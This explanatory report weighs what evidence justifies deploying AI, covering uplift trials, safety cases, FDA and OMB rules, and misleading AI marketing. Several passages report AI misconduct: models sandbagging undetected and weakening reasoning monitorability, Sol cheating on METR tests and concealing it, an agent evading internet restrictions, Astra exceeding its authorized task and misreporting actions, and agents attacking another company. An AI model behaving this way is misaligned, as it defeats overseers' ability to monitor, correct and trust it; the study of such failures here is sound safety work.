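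Organisations often skip that demonstration. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a "functionality assumption", common among sellers, policymakers and even critics of AI, that deployed systems basically work. The paper starts from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and keeps 283 in which a failure of the technology itself reportedly caused harm. Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, for example, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. These incidents show that organisations have based important decisions on systems that did not work, though a database of controversies can't show how often AI fails.

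Raji and colleagues also warn against believing that the industry will "inevitably" overcome its known faults. Suppose the staff of a benefits office decide 100,000 claims a month and get 2% wrong. The best available model gets 5% wrong, and its vendor expects a successor in six months that will get only 1% wrong. If the office switches now, it makes 3,000 extra mistakes a month, or 18,000 before the successor arrives. The successor would make 1,000 fewer mistakes a month than the staff, so it would take 18 months to offset them. If the office waits, it avoids the extra mistakes and can still adopt the successor when it arrives.

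Fast progress is a poor reason to switch early, because it also shortens the wait for the successor. If the successor is a year late, the extra mistakes total 54,000. Switching early might save the office money or help it learn how to use the model, but it could learn nearly as much from a pilot in which staff still make the decisions.

### Which failures would a better model fix?

Raji and colleagues sort failures by cause, which helps in judging whether a larger model would fix them. The last column is an inference from their examples.

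| Type of failure | Example | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Predicting crime without accurate records of when and where crimes occur | No, because the data do not exist |
| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, built on records so faulty that the state discarded two-thirds of them | Only if someone also repairs the data |
| Failure after deployment | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of what *not* to do | Probably |
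| Communication failure | Amazon marketed facial recognition with lower confidence settings than it later said police should use | No |

A forecast that models will improve is therefore relevant to only some of these failures, and even then the improvement has to appear where people use the system. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test may not be enough. Raji and colleagues describe a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had installed. When outside researchers tested it, its risk estimates were poor in other hospital settings. In Las Vegas, police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. A test with good photographs would not have revealed this problem.

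The break-in at Hugging Face makes one part of the 2022 argument much harder to accept. Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", since the system would first have to work. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to attack another company, but OpenAI could not rely on them to stay within their limits.

### Approving an improvement in advance

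The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers plan for a better version of a device without relying on that version. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device that uses AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

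Suppose software for reading brain scans finds 90% of haemorrhages, and the manufacturer expects more training data to raise this to 94%. The plan might require the new version to find at least 93% in scans it has never processed, with no more false alarms than before. If it finds only 92%, the manufacturer keeps selling the old version. Patients never depend on the forecast, because the 90% version had to be good enough for the FDA to authorise it.

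The FDA published a draft of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. The recommendations are nonbinding. They suit narrow devices better than general-purpose models because a manufacturer has to describe a change beforehand, and developers are still bad at predicting how a much larger model will do on a particular task.

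### Testing before government use

US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that replaced a Biden-era one.

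The agency's tests must reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world. If the agency can't inspect the model, it can send the model test questions or give the vendor test data and collect the results. It must also write an impact assessment that supports the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis and compares it with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.

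Agencies must reassess a system after any significant modification, so good results for one model do not automatically cover its successor. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

The requirements have two main exceptions. An agency can run a pilot of limited size and duration without meeting every requirement if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary.

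Expecting a better model is not a ground for a waiver, though an officer might stretch the second ground to cover it. The lack of a minimum accuracy in the memorandum is a larger gap, because an agency could test a system properly, find it mediocre and use it anyway.

### Selling a future ability

A driver-assistance system can work well with a driver and still be far from ready to drive alone. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100. One mistake goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, so the system would have to be a hundred times more reliable to be as safe without the driver. If the system's name leads drivers to trust it too much and they correct only 90 out of 100, uncorrected mistakes become ten times as common, even though the software is the same.

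California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over advertising of this kind. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, Tesla marketed its cars from May 2021 with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said the system was "designed to be able to" make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Customers were buying cars that needed a driver, even if the wording might have been honest as a statement of Tesla's plans. Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms* quotes the DMV as saying that the cars could not operate autonomously at the time of the advertisements "and cannot now".

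An administrative law judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and, as Electrek (2026) reports, proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturer's suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name before the dealer suspension took effect. On 17 February, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

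The case changed how Tesla describes its cars, but the finding came more than four and a half years after the advertising began, which is long enough for a company to sell many cars.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied a similar principle to DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In a letter, the FTC (2025) called the claims "unsubstantiated". On that charge, the company's lack of good evidence was enough, so the FTC did not need to compare the chatbot with lawyers itself.

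ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay can't advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. It can make the claim later if it tests a new model and finds that it performs that well.

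Raji and colleagues explain that the FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. However, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, so a seller may still profit from advertising an ability early. These rules also do little about a buyer who knows that an ability is missing and deploys the system anyway.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

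OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over the contract terms for the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because of reliability, whereas its objection to surveillance was mainly about democratic values. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted the offer. He did not specify what test or error rate would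 change his mind, so the department could not tell how much improvement would be enough.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". In the department's view, a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That position does not depend on the models being ready for autonomous weapons.

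After Anthropic refused, the department determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later it ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

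Both sides were worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would lack the judgement to act without supervision, while the department feared that it would refuse to act. The court considered only whether the department's concern was reasonable. It did not decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, and a finding that the department may drop a supplier is not evidence that any supplier's model is ready.

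The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A California judge had ruled for Anthropic in a separate case in August. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court probably will.

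Whoever wants to remove the human should have to prove that the model is reliable, but that leaves open whether the supplier or the military should judge the proof. The department could have insisted on "any lawful use" in the contract and still kept Claude out of autonomous weapons until its own tests showed the model was reliable. A supplier that doubts its product is fit for a purpose also has good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

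### Safety properties

Some people hope that larger models will also be safer. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence for this. Its three experiments tested whether models trained on human feedback could avoid harmful output, such as stereotypes, when instructed to. This "moral self-correction" appeared at 22 billion parameters and typically improved with model size and further training. Ganguli and colleagues thought that models of that size could follow instructions and learn complex ideas of harm, and they expressed "cautious optimism".

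A developer who treated 22 billion parameters as the point at which models become safe would have read too much into this finding. The models corrected themselves when told to, so the finding does not cover users who give no such instruction or give the opposite one. Later, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) found the ability in models below the reported size, so the threshold was less firm than it first appeared. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves, so the ability may also have been shallower than it first appeared.

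Other safety properties can get worse as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that in September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra's written reasoning compared with that of previous models. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

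One reason is that this safeguard depends partly on a limitation of the models. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, which was encouraging for monitoring. Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol does. Greater capability may improve a safety property that requires competence, such as recognising a trick, but it is likely to weaken one that depends on a limitation. This is a serious problem for plans that make reliable monitoring a condition for training more capable models.

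OpenAI also changed Astra's design, though, so its results don't isolate the effect of scale. Astra used a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Forecasts based on scale alone cannot account for design changes like this. The experts that Fortune (2026) interviewed did not necessarily blame looping for the drop in monitorability, but they feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

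Several of Astra's other safety properties improved. It resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents better than Sol did, and it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, so much of the improvement came from deliberate work. If the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, part of the drop in flags could also come from Astra writing less of its reasoning down. Anyone whose deployment relies on several safety properties has to check each one again in the new model.

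### Preparing on the strength of a forecast

Projections are more useful for deciding when to start preparing. Suppose an agency needs 18 months to buy a system, connect it to its records and train staff. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. An agency that waits for a demonstration before starting will get the ability 18 months after the demonstration, and one that writes its requirements around today's models may buy something obsolete.

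The agency can avoid both problems by preparing early but using the model only if it passes a test. In a hypothetical case, having the system 18 months sooner is worth $10 million, preparations cost $2 million and are wasted if the model falls short, and using an inadequate model causes another $50 million of harm. If the agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the ability will arrive in time, its choices compare as follows.

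| Choice | Expected result | Worth doing if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now, use only after a reliable test | Gain of $5.2 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2) | 17% |
| Prepare now, use without a test | Loss of $14.8 million (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 52) | 84% |

A forecast that easily justifies preparing for a deployment can still fall far short of justifying the deployment itself. A contract can therefore pay for the preparatory work first and let the larger purchase take effect only when the model passes a test. Raji and colleagues recommend performance requirements in procurement for much the same reason. Many federal contracts give the agency an option to extend them, which is a convenient point for such a test. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) uses that point for a different purpose, telling agencies to add new terms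 to language-model contracts before they exercise an option.

The contract also has to limit how often the vendor can retake the test. An inadequate model with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95^10). The agency should draw new cases from its own work for each attempt and should not give the vendor the answers.

Without a test, a buyer may have little recourse. Raji and colleagues note that US law often implies a warranty that goods are fit for a buyer's particular purpose, but compensation is roughly limited to the value of the sale. The benefits office might recover what it paid, but that money would not compensate people who had wrongly lost their benefits.

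The buyer also needs to keep its old process running until the new system passes, or it may be unable to refuse one that fails. A large contract can make refusal difficult even when the problems are obvious. After Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies, its governor persisted with an automated welfare system even though application denials had risen by 54%.

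## What evidence would justify deploying a model?

Evidence justifies a deployment if it supports a specific claim about that deployment, for example that a chatbot open to the public will not help a novice make a biological weapon. No single test can support such a claim for a frontier model, so developers have to combine several kinds of evidence. While a model lacks the dangerous ability, tests of the model itself can provide most of the evidence. Once it has the ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work.

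### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the cheapest and most artificial evidence to the most realistic.

| Evidence about a hazardous capability | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The model knows enough that it might have the ability | It probably lacks the ability, if the questions are much easier than the real task |
| Tests with strong elicitation | The model can do the task under test conditions | These testers could not get it to do the task with the time and tools they had |
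| Controlled trials with people | The model helps people like the participants | Any help was too small for a trial of that size to detect |
| Attacks on the safeguards by outside testers | The safeguards have a hole, which the developer may be able to fix | Breaking them takes more skill or time than the testers had |
| Limited release with monitoring | The problem arises in real use, while few people have access | The problem is rare among the chosen users, if the monitoring would catch it |
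| Records from use | The model has contributed to harm | Known harm has been rare so far, under past conditions |

A bad result usually proves more than a good one here, and the reverse is true for a relied-upon capability.

Records from actual use are the most realistic evidence, but a developer cannot have them before a model's first release. Those of a similar earlier model may help.

Low benchmark scores used to be good evidence that a model lacked an ability, because a model that knew less virology than the experts was unlikely to replace one. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, and METR (2026) concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

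The next step is to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

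The models often did even better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. This is called an *elicitation gap*. Because of it, a trial with inexperienced users can understate what a practised attacker would get from a model, and beginners may achieve less with a model than it does when tested alone.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Computer tasks leave out the manual side of biology, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also help novices with this manual work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random 76 of them could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77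 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence for making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

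Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group completed each step, except the last one in DNA assembly.

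Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate decrease, no effect and more than a doubling. They added this analysis after so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

The trial does not show that the models of mid-2025 were dangerous. Participants with AI were no more likely to finish than the internet group, and the organisers gave them a laboratory and materials that an attacker would lack. The trial is also good evidence against a very large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.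 These forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because many participants did not use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem.

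### Would a newer model do better?

The result is a poor guide to later models, because mistakes by the 2025 models explain part of it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In DNA assembly, 60 people in the AI group had asked for materials, and 56 appeared to have chosen the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, and by their last attempt 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces. Four more were using the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did.

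Those figures change the explanation for the low success rate. The hands-on work looks like the main obstacle if 12 of 56 people succeed, but bad advice looks much more important if the figure is 12 of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If a newer model had put all 60 people on the right path and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who avoided the mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it shows how a model could become much more helpful without improving anyone's manual skills.

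A newer, larger trial covered only planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts. Participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, either with the model from the start, with only the internet, or with the internet on one day and the model on the next. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

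Amazon's team had defined "material" uplift beforehand as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for people who wrote a new plan and for people who revised an old one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and strengthened its content filter. When the team repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

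Setting the rule in advance made the result harder to dismiss, but the rule seems too lenient for a hazardous capability. An attacker can use a model in whichever way works best, so uplift in either kind of planning should be enough for concern. The chemical plans did not meet the standard even though experts rated 69% of the instruction in that field as equal to an expert's. No one carried out a plan, so the scores depend on expert judgement of what would work.

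Neither trial tested experts, and a model may help them in different ways. METR thinks studies of expert teams are essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

Trials also take too long to run before every release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models in that time. METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are reliable. This works only if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release when a trial gives a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

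### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bring that upper limit down to 10 failures in a million uses, testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

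The formula also assumes that every run adds new information. If testers write 300 prompts by rewording ten scenarios, and the model treats each scenario the same way however they word it, they really have ten runs. The limit is then about 26%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

A model that can recognise a test causes a similar problem. METR observed GPT‑5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of the 300 runs then show how it behaves when it treats the situation as real, and testers would not know which 30. With so few informative runs, the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

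Clean results on one test may not carry over to a different test either. Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests with very hard tasks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target through software or a supplier that it trusts. The two results can both be true because the situations differed, and neither is a general measure of whether Astra stays within its limits.

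A limited release provides far more runs than a laboratory test and puts the model in real situations. OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to selected organisations and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. To see what a few days can establish, suppose 200 organisations each give a model 50 tasks a day for a week, and the developer's monitors report no failures. If the monitors catch a share d of all failures, the limit is

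p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With 70,000 tasks and perfect monitoring, that is about 43 failures in a million uses. If the monitors catch only a tenth of failures, it is about 430. Better monitoring can therefore be as valuable as a longer trial, but it helps only if the developer responds fast enough. Mint reports that when one of OpenAI's research models evaded its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, monitors alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

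A developer can learn about accidents by releasing a model to trusted organisations, since ordinary customers will have many of the same ones. It will learn much less about misuse, because it has chosen users who are unlikely to attempt it.

Records from general use include attackers, but they can miss much of the harm. A company can count the dangerous requests it catches, but it won't know when someone gets useful advice without being noticed. For harms that happen months later and far from the company's systems, d may be close to zero, in which case even a billion uses without a known disaster are weak evidence of safety. The record also applies to a particular model with particular tools, so it supports confidence in a new version only to the extent that the two are similar.

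### A test that could not settle the question

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT‑5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

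| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model could have solved all of them honestly. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

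How to treat cheating in a test depends on what the test is for. A company that wants to give the model a week of programming should count cheating as failure, because it would not get the work it asked for. Someone assessing the danger of a cyberattack should pay attention to the cheating, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is part of the skill an attack requires.

The same estimates can be enough for one decision but not another. In the earlier safety margin example, the danger level was a time horizon of 40 hours, and the company had to start building safeguards at 8 hours. All three estimates are above 8 hours, so the company should start. But one is below 40 hours and two are above, so the test could not show whether the model had already reached the danger level.

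METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable use of several weak sources, but METR's conclusion depends partly on figures from OpenAI, whose model it was assessing.

### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A good one has a precise claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step, and conditions under which the developer would withdraw the claim. The developer should choose those conditions before release, when it is less tempted to explain away a bad result.

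Suppose a developer wants to release a hypothetical model to the public for six months and says that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The argument has four steps:

1. A novice has to complete every stage of the work, and almost none can complete a particular stage without help.
2. Even with strong elicitation, the model does not help enough with that stage to change this.
3. Nobody will elicit much more from the model over the next six months than the testers did.
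4. The model did not hide its ability during the tests.

The Hong trial would be useful for the first step, because it measured how rarely novices succeed with the internet alone. Benchmarks and a new trial could support the second. For the third, the developer could fine-tune the model on related harmless tasks, measure how much it improves, and leave a margin for further progress. The fourth is the hardest. Testers could read the model's reasoning and check for scores that rise suspiciously after a little fine-tuning, but a model that hides its ability well might pass both checks.

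The argument holds only if all four steps are true. If the developer is 90% confident in each step and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 66% confident in the whole argument (0.9^4). Extensive evidence for the second step cannot make up for a weak fourth step.

If a new trial finds that the model triples a novice's chance of completing the difficult stage, the second step is false, and more tests of the same kind will not change that. The developer needs an argument based on safeguards instead.

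| Part of the case | While the model lacks the ability | Once the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot give a novice enough help | A novice who wants that help will very probably fail to get it |
| Main evidence | Benchmarks, elicited tests and trials with people | Attacks by outside testers, monitoring results and security tests |
| Assumption most likely to fail | The testers saw nearly all that the model can do | Attackers will not be much better than the testers |
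| Reasons to withdraw the claim | A new tool or method raises the model's scores above a fixed level, or six months pass | Testers find a way through that the developer can't close within a few days, or someone steals the weights |

The safeguards argument has to cover persistent attackers. Suppose each attempt to get round the safeguards works with probability s, and each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability b. The chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban is

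s / [s + (1 − s) × b]

If 1% of attempts work and 20% of failures lead to a ban, the attacker succeeds 4.8% of the time. If half of failures lead to a ban, this falls to 2%. But if the attacker can open five accounts, the 4.8% rises to about 22%. Checking the identity of users may therefore do as much for the safety case as making the model refuse more often. (Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula ignores.)

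Outside testing provides the estimate of s, and the same arithmetic applies when the testers find nothing. If skilled testers work for 1,000 hours without finding a way through, attackers might still find as many as three in the next 1,000 hours. The developer should test again after fixing a hole, because the repair may block only the attack that was found or may open another hole.

The two arguments differ most if people outside the developer obtain the model's weights. A model that lacks the ability remains fairly safe unless someone trains the ability into it, but one that depends on safeguards does not. A developer that publishes its model's weights can therefore rarely rely on the safeguards argument.

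### Published arguments and their limits

Developers and evaluators have published arguments with many of these parts, whether or not they call them safety cases. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a 2025 coding model, METR argued that the model could not automate AI research or survive by copying itself. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT‑5 were unlikely to create these risks. It then argued that the new model was a small improvement, because its time horizon was between 75 minutes and almost six hours and it had no changes in tools, architecture or training incentives that seemed critical to the risk.

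Extending an existing argument to a new model is a sensible way to avoid starting again each time, but it has limits. Astra used a different architecture, so a developer could not have extended the argument to it without new evidence. Small improvements can also add up to a large one. If developers compare each model only with the last, nobody may notice when the original argument stops applying, so someone should regularly compare the newest model with the one that had the full assessment.

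OpenAI's argument for Astra is of the second type because the company accepts that the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI cites training that makes the model harder to *jailbreak* (to talk out of its restrictions), including in long tasks. It also cites a programme in which its staff and outsiders attack the safeguards and OpenAI fixes the weaknesses they find. The argument also covers harm that the model might cause on its own, even without a malicious user. For example, Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI uses it internally.

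A policy that sets conditions for withdrawing a model should also set conditions for continuing. OpenAI did something like this for Astra's successors. It held back some large training runs while it set stricter requirements for the environment they would run in, and it restarted one on 28 August.

Precise numbers can make a safety case look more certain than it is. Suppose a case concludes that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

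0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

That is six times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Even if more tests reduced the stated risk to zero, the overall chance would still be 1 in 2,000. The best way to reduce it further is to have someone look for mistakes in the argument, ideally someone who would gain nothing from the release.

Independent evaluators can do this only if they have enough access and freedom. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual restrictions, access to its raw reasoning, and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation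 as robust formal oversight.

METR also found Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment somewhat reassuring, because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company would report it. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This reasoning is sound, but it means that a clean record could come from either good behaviour or successful concealment. To tell which is more likely, a developer can instruct a model to misbehave in secret and count how often the monitors notice. If they usually do, a clean record from normal use is much stronger evidence of good behaviour.

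### When tests decided against release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model as planned. The model was supposed to do complex work with less human help. In tests, it sometimes went beyond its authorized task without asking and did not always report its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

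The evidence could be decisive because it concerned behavior that customers rely on. Customers who leave a model to work alone need it to stay within its instructions and tell them the truth about its work. The tests showed that the model did so less reliably than OpenAI required, so the company did not have to prove that the model would cause a disaster. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The comparison made the decision easier because customers already had a model that behaved better.

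Mint reports that the new model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Someone who looked only at how many tasks the model finished might have considered it the better product. A model can even score higher on a test of usefulness by ignoring its limits, if doing so lets it finish more tasks.

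The decision shows that test results can stop a planned release even when no law requires it. However, it is unclear how much the decision depended on the test results alone. Only days earlier, OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models after a series of security incidents. A release would have been awkward, although the latest incident involved a different model. News reports also did not name the two evaluations or give the score needed to pass. If OpenAI published both, outsiders could check whether the company lowered its standard for the next model.

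## Should the check come before release, internal use or training?

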